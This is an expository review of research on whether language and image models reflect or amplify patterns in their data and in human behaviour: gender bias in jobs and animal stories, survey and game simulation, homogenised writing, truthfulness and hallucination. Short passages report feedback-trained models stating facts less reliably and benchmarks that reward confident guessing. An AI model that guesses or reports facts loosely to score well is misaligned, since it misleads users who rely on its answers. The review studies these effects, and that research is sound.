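*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* covers commercial image generators tested in July and August 2025. Each generator received 75 requests for a picture of someone at work, 25 each for typically male, typically female and mixed professions.

| Professions | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
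| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 |
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 |

The audit reports that the generators amplified the skew in both male-dominated and female-dominated professions. Its averages support this for the male-dominated ones. In the female-dominated ones, the images contained slightly more men than the workforce does, so the generators, if anything, dampened the skew, although the difference was not statistically significant. Like Chen and colleagues' language models, the generators shifted the overall gender balance while largely preserving the order of professions by gender share (the correlation with the workforce was 0.87), but they shifted it towards men.

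Generators with similar overall shares of men can depict professions very differently. Men were 46.7% of the people in images from Runway's Gen-4 and 48.6% in those from Amazon's Nova Canvas. But Gen-4 drew men for 96% of the typically male professions and 4% of the typically female ones, while Nova Canvas drew them for 64% and 37.5%. Of the 13 generators, Gen-4 had the strongest amplification and Nova Canvas the strongest dampening.

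Each generator made only one image per request, so each of those percentages is based on about 25 images. The author got the labour figures by asking four language models to look them up. The author works for Aymara, whose software wrote the requests and judged the images, though a human rater agreed with the software on 135 of 140 images.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) also reports a skew toward men, with Midjourney depicting a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Women are the majority in seven of those 11 and make up 41.1% of newscasters, while the other three have no published figure. The count alone doesn't show how much Midjourney exaggerates the share of men, because many of the other 56 occupations may be mostly male in reality.

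### Animals who are almost never female

Language models favour male characters in some stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a farm or a river. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing in the line indicated its gender. Of the 23,800 continuations, 40.6% used masculine pronouns for the animal and 2.2% used feminine ones. Two used "they", and the rest used "it" or just repeated the animal's name.

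The human comparison comes from about 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who completed almost the same line. Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. But people saw only the river version, and the models wrote somewhat more female animals there than elsewhere. With the setting held constant, the figures are:

| River stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Feminine share of gendered animals |
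|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Models | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 8% |

The models wrote fewer male and fewer female animals than people did, and their male skew was stronger only among the animals that received a gender. Published fiction gives a similar reference point. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, which would make about a third of the gendered animals female. University of Washington (2026) adds that cats, ducks and birds in the books were exceptions and leaned slightly female.

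The models differed widely. In 4,200 stories, Mistral Medium wrote nine female animals, all of them cats. OLMo 3 seldom assigned animals a gender, but about 22% of the gendered ones were female, close to the human figure.

### Why stories about people and animals differ

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' stories about people, GPT-4o's share of men was 19 percentage points lower than the share in the workforce. In the animal stories, it wrote roughly 14 males for every female.

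Finkley and colleagues expected developers to have trained their models to avoid bias in stories about doctors or flight attendants, which have had a lot of public attention, but not in stories about bears. They also suggest that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard against bias. These ideas are in some tension, since the first implies that nobody adjusted the models for animal stories and the second implies that calling an animal "it" is an adjustment. Both could be true if the models learned to avoid gender in other contexts and carried the habit over to animals, but the study didn't test either idea.

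Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap more simply. Chen and colleagues required a full name, which usually signals a gender, and van der Linden and colleagues' profiles had a gender field, whereas an animal can be called "it". If models use "it" mainly where people would write "she", female characters become rarer. Cats fit this explanation because people made them female more often than any other animal, and the models avoided giving them a gender in 89% of river stories, compared with 53% for people.

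Dogs don't fit this pattern. In the river stories, the models used neutral wording for dogs less often than people did, yet across all settings only 19 of 3,400 dogs were female. Something must also make "he" the default for animals, and children's books are an obvious candidate. If so, post-training may have changed the default for people with jobs but not for animals.

Researchers could help to separate these explanations by testing OLMo 3, an open model family, at every training stage. They could give each version the same unfinished line, once about a baker and once about a bear, and record the probabilities of "he", "she" and "it". If the base model favoured "he" for both and post-training changed the probabilities only for the baker, that would support the idea of a selective adjustment. If the probabilities for the two already differed in the base model, the corpus would be the more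 likely cause.

### What an outside audit leaves open

None of these designs can show whether a surplus of women comes from the corpus, post-training, decoding, or software that rewrites requests before they reach the model. Walsh, the senior researcher on the animal study, said of proprietary models that "we can only poke at them from the outside," according to a university news release quoted by Nield.

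Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus to post-training because GPT-2 XL, which was released before such training was common, wrote male protagonists in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data. The open-corpus comparisons are better evidence that post-training can raise women's share, but they don't show at which stage of training a commercial model's surplus begins. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already represented women above their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations they screened.

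Decoding is easier to test from outside, since many developers let users change the temperature. Changing it made little difference in the animal stories. Van der Linden and colleagues used only the default settings, so their audit can't show whether a higher temperature would produce more varied workers.

Asking a model for its reasons doesn't help either. Kotek and colleagues tested one model on two sentences that differed only in the pronoun. It took "he" to mean the professor and "she" to mean the teaching assistant, and both times it said that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

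The results are also limited to particular prompts and countries. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt, and nearly all the comparisons here are with the US workforce. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them but skew toward men when they generate media in local languages. The surplus of women in English stories may therefore not appear in other languages.

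Official statistics also limit which people an audit can cover. US labour data have no category for non-binary workers. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of 12 language models, found that GPT-5 mini placed 41% of its non-binary personas in IT and software. Without a workforce figure for comparison, there is no way to tell whether that share exaggerates a real pattern or reflects no real pattern at all.

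Commercial models also change faster than researchers can audit them. Van der Linden and colleagues could not test other prompts on all the models they had audited, because the providers had already withdrawn some versions. A new version can behave quite differently from an older one. Male animals appeared in 40% of GPT-4o's stories and 65% of GPT-5.1's.

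## What post-training does to the match with human behaviour

Post-training can reverse the gender skew in a model's stories about jobs, but this is a narrow test. Other studies compare base and post-trained models with people's choices in games, survey answers and writing. Most of them use human behaviour, rather than the training corpus, as the reference distribution, so a base model that matches people closely isn't necessarily matching its training data.

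### Predicting people's moves in games

In the largest comparison, Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with a post-trained model from the same developer. They used 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of game: bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller, negotiating a price, and playing simple matrix games ten times in a row. One of the matrix games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

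For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far, then read its probabilities for next words such as "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. They later repeated the test with matrix games played only once and with choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
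|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four kinds of repeated game, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers had excluded about half of the 480 comparisons, either because one of the models put too little probability on valid answers or because neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. The exclusions don't explain the result, since base models won 380 when all 480 comparisons were included. Base models also won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

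Prompt format doesn't explain the base models' advantage either. Base models normally continue plain text, while post-trained models are trained on conversations with markers around each turn. When both models in a pair received plain text, base models won by 5.0 to 1. When both received the conversation format, which was unfamiliar to the base models, base models won by 5.3 to 1. In bargaining and negotiation, base models still led by 105 to 3 when both models were told to predict what a participant had decided.

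The advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The difference also grew in negotiation (from 0.35 to 0.43) and in the repeated matrix games (from 0.04 to 0.11).

Even the better model in each comparison was a poor predictor, reaching a correlation of 0.5 in only four comparisons, although a perfect forecaster would also score below 1 if people decide partly at random. Because a correlation does not measure how often a model accepts offers overall, the study tests only whether models can predict which offers people will accept, which is not quite the same as reflection.

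Some post-trained models' predictions were negatively correlated with people's decisions. In bargaining, Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 afterwards, so it tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted. Overconfidence can weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't normally make it negative.

### What people do and what they endorse

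Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches models how people believe one should behave. Raters prefer answers that are fair and cooperative, but players in a long game also bluff, retaliate and return favours. If they are right, a post-trained model should match human behaviour well when people follow a norm and badly when the history of a game leads them to depart from it.

The results for one-shot games and lotteries fit this account. They also count against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's abilities, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. The repeated games show a similar change over time. In bargaining, post-trained models won by 61 to 32 in the first round but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though margins that small could be due to chance.

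The researchers also compared results from the one-shot games with Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "normative" can mean either rational according to game theory or approved of by people, and the two can differ. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while raters who like cooperation would presumably prefer them to cooperate. One-shot games are also common in textbooks, so post-trained models may just be better at recalling the standard answers. A direct test would ask people which move a player ought to make, then check whether post-training brings models closer to their answers.

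### Answering a survey and predicting its results

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the answers to 1,498 US opinion poll questions with the public's responses. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public less closely than its base models did, and leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The feedback-trained and base models were not matched pairs, so other differences between them may have contributed.

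One of the feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that it came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups. It therefore amplified the majority view in those groups to near-unanimity.

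Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared Llama-2-7B directly with its chat version. They used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along an ordered scale, such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", to turn one distribution into the other. The base model's distance from people's answers was 0.173, barely better than spreading probability evenly over the options (0.178), while the chat model's was 0.308. The chat model tended to favour one answer letter, such as "A", so part of its error may come from the multiple-choice format rather than from any opinion.

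The researchers then trained both models on the answer distributions for 3,229 other survey questions. The distances fell to 0.106 for the base model and 0.109 for the chat model, so post-training had not permanently removed what the chat model needed for the task. A gap between the models remained on questions from a different survey organisation (0.121 against 0.148).

Later work separates two tasks that these tests mix together. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked three pairs of models 59 economic questions from a US survey. In one task, a model repeatedly answered an interviewer as an individual participant, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The figures below are total variation distances from the real survey, so a lower figure means a closer match.

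| Models | Answering as individuals: base | Answering as individuals: post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the models much worse at answering as individuals, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to get more varied answers. It made the stated percentages more accurate in two of the three pairs. When the base models answered as individuals, they did hardly better than an even split between the options, which would score 0.271. They did better on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for answers close to the right one.

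Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the models placed groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Post-training therefore turned dampening into amplification on a subject other than gender and jobs.

The researchers link the doubling to stereotyped role-play, but a general loss of variety could also produce it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another choose an option. If a model exaggerates each group's majority as much as halving the temperature would, the shares become 69% and 31%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 38. Shares of 80% and 70% would become 94% and 84%, so the gap would stay at about 10 points. Checking whether the doubling occurs mainly on questions where the groups have opposite majorities would help separate the two explanations.

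### Newer survey benchmarks

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested 45 models. A model scores 100 for matching the human answers perfectly and 0 for predicting an even split between the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and lowered them where opinion was most divided. The effect changed from a gain to a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two options means a split of roughly 76 to 24. When the researchers averaged the results for questions with similar entropy, the relationship between entropy and the change in score was almost a straight line (r = −0.94).

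Two features of the test make the difference between base and post-trained models harder to interpret. The researchers read the base models' probabilities directly but asked post-trained models to state percentages, so the two kinds of model did different tasks. Also, a base model that has learned little about a question and spreads its probability evenly across the answers will automatically do well when people are evenly divided. Some of the base models' advantage on those questions may therefore come from having learned little about them.

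The worst results were on datasets about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories, where even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than assuming an even split between the answers would. This fits the idea that post-trained models under-represent things people do but don't endorse, although these datasets may also be hard for other reasons.

Later results suggest that the spread of answers is still a weak point. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and scored how well the distributions of their answers matched. A second sample of real people scored 0.99, and no language model scored above 0.90. But the best models did as well as real people on the overall score, which also covers relationships between answers, so a good overall score can hide a poor match between distributions. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found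 that models reproduced people's preferences under different conditions reasonably well but missed the variability in how much people said they would buy, including unusually large and small quantities.

Another problem with stated percentages is that the model may have been trained on the poll's published results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) addresses this by including 250 questions from polls that began in October or November 2026, too late for the results to be in the tested models' training data.

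### Less varied writing

Writing leaves far more room for variety than survey answers do. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) is unusual in comparing a model's writing with likely training data. It defines generative monoculture as output that varies less than the source data in some attribute. One test compared the sentiment of generated book reviews with that of reviews posted by readers on the website Goodreads. Another compared programming solutions, where models used a narrower range of algorithms than people did.

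A narrower range can be an improvement or a loss. If most of the missing algorithms are slow, a programmer is better off without them. But if every generated review of a book is favourable, a reader can't learn from them how the book divided its audience. The paper also notes that if many companies receive similar code, they may share the same security flaws.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues looked for repetition within and between models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. A single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media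 page.

Any two answers to the same request will have something in common, so those numbers need a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the repetition.

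Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used dozens of less common ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that there are two clusters but accept that the answers are concentrated.

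The 80.5% figure shows amplification only if people compare time to a river less often than that, and neither study collected human answers. The repetition also can't be attributed to post-training, because the comparison included no base models. The matched pairs of base and post-trained models in *Emulate or Estimate?* are better evidence that post-training increases repetition. Measured by shared pairs of adjacent words, the post-trained models' survey answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied.

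### Do newer models exaggerate human errors more?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argued that language models amplify human biases and that the problem gets worse with each generation of models. The paper is a commentary on earlier studies and contains no new data.

The commentary's citations support a narrower claim than its title suggests. It cites three studies of tasks from psychology for the idea that models exaggerate human reasoning errors. For the claim that biases are growing across generations, it cites five other works, which mostly concern social biases, such as judging people by their dialect or face. It therefore cites nothing to show that reasoning errors, the "cognitive distortions" of its title, are growing. The main text is also more cautious than the abstract, where it says that "many" biases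 "appear to be" increasing.

The commentary also treats training data and people as a single reference when it says that studies typically find effects exaggerated relative to both. In one of its main examples, models given the same content in African American English or standard English were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs, and the underlying stereotypes were more negative than anything people today willingly say. This compares models' hidden associations with people's public statements, but people's hidden associations may also be worse than what they say. The comparison also doesn't show what the training text contained. In another cited work, on image generators, comparing outputs with better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion.

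A rise in bias from one generation of models to the next wouldn't show amplification either. Newer models, like larger ones, may just learn an existing bias more accurately, and their data and post-training also differ from those of older models.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claim that a model can give unbiased answers to direct questions about prejudice and still make biased decisions is better supported. They argue that post-training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association intact. This agrees with the finding that scores on stereotype tests changed little across the later stages of training.

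Post-training doesn't seem to change reasoning errors in a consistent direction. Shapira and colleagues cite one study in which instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that base models lacked, and another in which models predicted more rational choices than people actually make. The same model can do both, because making a biased choice and predicting someone else's choice are different tasks. But these findings don't support a general rule that post-training magnifies human errors.

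### Advising people and imitating them

Post-training can make a model a better adviser but less accurate at simulating people. A post-trained model follows instructions, often estimates public opinion better than its base model, and comes closer to game theory's recommendations in simple games. These traits are useful in an adviser, although none of these studies measured the quality of advice directly. They are less useful to a company that tests a pay offer on a thousand simulated employees. If the simulated employees are all reasonable but the real ones resent a promise the company broke last year, the company may fail to foresee a strike.

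The two roles also overlap, because good advice on a negotiation depends on predicting how the other side will react to a third low offer. For survey questions, asking a post-trained model what share of people would give each answer worked better than having it play each person. Asking what share would refuse an offer may also work better, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test stated percentages in their games. Users can't switch to the base versions of the leading commercial models, because developers don't release them.

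## Does matching the data count as aligned behaviour?

Whether a model should match human behaviour depends partly on the task. A company that simulates its workforce needs a model that reproduces its employees' resentment, but an employee who asks for advice doesn't need a resentful model. Some arguments for matching, however, would apply even to an assistant that does many different tasks.

### Arguments for matching

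Matching seems to keep the developer's own views out of the model. If women are 25% of the engineers in a corpus, keeping that share in the model's stories seems to involve no decision about what the share should be. A developer who raises it to 50% has made that decision, and another developer may choose a different number.

But developers choose the data sources, filter them and decide how much weight each one gets long before they measure any rates in the data. Even with a fixed corpus, they have to choose which passages to match. In LAION, for example, the share of women among engineers depends heavily on whether the captions mention gender. Matching therefore limits a developer's discretion without removing it. The argument still holds in a weaker form. If a model departs from a reference chosen in advance, something in training or decoding caused the departure, and the developer should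 be able to explain it.

It is also easier to check a model against data than against an ideal. People who disagree about how many fictional engineers should be women can still agree on how many there are in the corpus or the workforce. But the counts don't settle which reference to use, and that choice can change which model looks better. Touileb and colleagues tested two sizes of a Norwegian model, NB-BERT. The smaller one was close to an even gender split for more occupations (19%, against 11% for the larger), but the larger one matched the census for more (41%, against 37%).

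The argument from usefulness is more convincing, but it supports matching the rates in a population, which may differ from those in a corpus. Someone simulating an election needs voters in realistic proportions, a forecaster needs to know how often similar events have happened, and a doctor needs to know how common a disease is. A model that estimated the risks of travel from web text would rate plane crashes as more common than motorcycle crashes. A doctor who relied on how often the Pile mentions each racial group alongside a disease would expect mostly White patients, whatever the local population was.

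### A representative range of views

A better corpus might solve part of this problem. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) argues that every language model is a model of some variety of language, meaning a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what setting and when, such as twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. A corpus is a sample from that population, and may be a poor one. If a corpus of American English comes mostly from highly educated, middle-class white people in coastal cities, a model trained on it will tend to understand other Americans less well. It will also describe them mainly as that group does.

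Grieve and colleagues conclude that a corpus with the right mix of dialects and settings would bring a model closer to society's values, because people express those values in the way they use language. This is a good argument for better sampling, but better sampling can't correct distortions that all groups share. If caption writers of every background mention a mechanic's gender mainly when she is a woman, a perfectly balanced sample of captions will have the same reporting bias.

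They also concede that a model trained on a balanced corpus could still produce racist text, because the corpus would still contain some. Such a model would reflect society's views but not its moral aspirations. They propose giving more weight to the language of disadvantaged groups, or to worldviews that society wants to encourage. That may be sensible, but it gives up matching as the goal, because somebody has to choose the weights.

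*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a model's answers. It calls a model distributionally pluralistic if the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. The paper recommends this for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. It also describes an "Overton" pluralistic model, which presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and a steerable one, which adopts a perspective on request.

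The difference matters when someone asks for advice. Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy and 40% opposes it. If 1,000 users ask a distributionally pluralistic model for a one-word verdict, about 600 will get "support" and 400 "oppose". The totals match public opinion, but each user sees only one view, chosen at random. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the related objection that the overall distribution "is not what any given user experiences." It adds that a system can score well on the overall distribution and still give in whenever a user pushes back.

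Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model which matches a population will give harmful answers as often as that population does. They suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but deciding which answers are reasonable again requires a judgement that the data can't supply. They also ask which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should represent. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that opinions change over time and are shaped by inequality, so a model that copies them may reproduce existing exclusions.

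A matched total can also hide errors about the groups within it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportion to their share of the population. It assumes that each model represents its community well, and calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test. Suppose that 60% of one party and 40% of an equally large one support a policy, but their models give 69% and 31%. The combined figure is still 50%, so checking only the total would not reveal that the models exaggerate the gap between the parties.

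### From facts to norms

Even a perfect measurement of the world isn't enough to determine what a model should do, because no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. This principle is usually traced to the philosopher David Hume. For example, about 96% of US construction and extraction workers are men, but concluding that 96% of the builders in a model's stories should be men requires a further premise, such as that these stories should depict the workforce as it is.

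That premise is reasonable for some requests and not for others. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) treats both real-world shares and shares chosen by the user as legitimate targets. For instance, a user might want an educational text to represent genders equally. By Hume's principle, an even split doesn't follow from the facts any more than 96% does, so a developer who prefers an even split also has to give a reason.

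A corpus can also preserve rates that resulted from an injustice. Suppose women are 10% of the surgeons in text from a period when many hospitals refused to train them, and 40% in more recent text. If the corpus contains equal numbers of surgeons from each period, a model that matches it will make 25% of its surgeons women, which is wrong for both periods. If readers then take 25% as normal, the old exclusion may continue to affect who applies. The image search experiment by Kay and colleagues is evidence that what people see can change their estimates, but not that it affects careers.

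### Truth as a test case

Truthfulness is a good test of whether matching the training data is enough for aligned behaviour, because hardly anyone wants an assistant to state falsehoods as facts. People disagree more about other cases, such as the right share of female surgeons in fiction.

Training text contains mistakes, and a model can learn them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The paper calls such answers "imitative falsehoods" because they are false but likely given the training data.

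The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation is that they had learned the training text better, including its misconceptions. In line with this, larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception.

However, the test was somewhat unfair to large models. Lin and colleagues removed many of the questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, and they counted "no comment" as truthful, which helped models that gave uninformative answers. The models also always produced the most likely continuation, so some falsehoods may have come from amplification by the decoding rule rather than reflection of the training data.

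Larger models no longer tend to be less truthful on TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reported that the highest scores often came from the most capable models, and that the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Even base models seemed to improve with size, possibly because larger models are better at recognising when a prompt calls for the corrections in their training data rather than the superstitions. But base models still scored substantially lower than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training made models more truthful.

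These later scores come from multiple-choice versions of the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators then wrote a new version with two options per question. Models scored about the same on both, so they probably hadn't relied on such rules.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

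*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model can be forced to state falsehoods even if everything in its corpus is true. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

Suppose a corpus contains a million true statements about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the corpus. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest didn't mention that lunch. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further statements from the same source would describe lunches that are new to the model.

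A model that matches its source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to new lunches. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of the possible lunches are false, so almost all of that 20% goes to lunches that never happened.

The theorem makes this precise. If M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of statements n, then with a probability of at least 99%:

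share of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

This version assumes that, on average, the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are a million possible false statements about lunch for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model in the example must state falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time (0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007).

"Calibrated" here means a loose form of distributional calibration, in which the model may spread its probability evenly over a group of statements as long as the group's total matches the source. A model that only repeats statements about lunches from its corpus never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to new lunches, which should get 20%. This makes its miscalibration 0.2, so the theorem no longer implies that it must make errors.

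The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It gives no reason to expect a model to invent the kinds of facts that usually appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or to get sums wrong, since it can learn the rules of arithmetic. A model that matched the source perfectly, including facts missing from the corpus, such as what people had for lunch, would state no falsehoods either. The conflict with truth arises when a model imitates the source as well as a limited corpus allows.

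In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never invent anything, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

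Post-training could teach a model to abstain in this way, but developers often reward guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one gains one, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

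A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, all four scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. The article concludes that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated." Calibration here refers to the rates at which models state things, not to how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

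Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove, in the same mathematical setting, that innovation leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. They assume that a model can't tell which unseen statements are true, so the result doesn't apply to a model that works out a new sum correctly.

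Post-training can also move a model away from the truth. In one test in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training a model on human feedback reduced the association between the facts available to it and its claims from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still seemed to represent the facts internally but reported them less reliably. So departing from the training data isn't evidence that a model has become more truthful.

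### When is it wrong to rely on a base rate?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, starts with a case in which ignoring base rates is clearly a mistake. A pilot who identifies fighter planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian one. In that area, 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones but mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The probability that the attacker was Cambodian is therefore 12/29, or 41%. Most people who hear the case estimate a probability well above 50%.

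Her next case is the historian John Hope Franklin, who in 1995 hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of very few black members. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Nearly all of the club's many attendants were black men, so the woman hadn't ignored the base rate, but she had still made some kind of error.

Gendler thinks such cases reveal a dilemma for people who reject the racial categories that structure their society. Either they fail to absorb some true information about their society, which makes their beliefs less accurate, or they absorb it and spend mental effort controlling the associations it creates. She concludes that living in such a society appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable."

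The woman at the club also had better evidence than the base rate. Franklin wore a suit, and he pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform. Suppose the club had 40 black attendants in uniform and two black members in suits. About 95% of the black men there would be attendants, but none of those in suits would be. An accurate base rate can still give the wrong answer if it describes the wrong group, as with the training captions that didn't resemble the prompts.

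If the attendants had worn suits too, the guess would have been 95% likely to be right. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that such a belief can still wrong someone, because people have a claim on what others believe about them as well as on how others act. On this view, a belief can require more evidence when the moral stakes are higher.

Renée Bolinger, another philosopher, focuses on accepting a generalisation, which means reasoning as if it were settled that the person fits it. The woman could think it 95% likely that Franklin was an attendant and still ask before giving him an order. If insulting a member is 30 times as bad as asking an attendant an unnecessary question, she should ask unless the probability is above 30/31, or about 97%. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Bolinger adds that the harm from such mistakes falls disproportionately on members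 of the same group.

Bolinger's version seems easier to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence. The probability stays at 95%, and how morally bad a mistake would be affects only what a person may treat as settled.

Several replies to Gendler also reject the choice between accuracy and fairness. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic argue that people can properly consider how morally bad different errors would be when forming beliefs. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that avoiding automatic stereotyping often improves accuracy too, because even a stereotype with some basis in fact can distort how people interpret evidence about an individual. Medicine is a hard case for Puddifoot's reply, since a doctor who treats all groups as equally likely to have a disease may miss a real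 difference.

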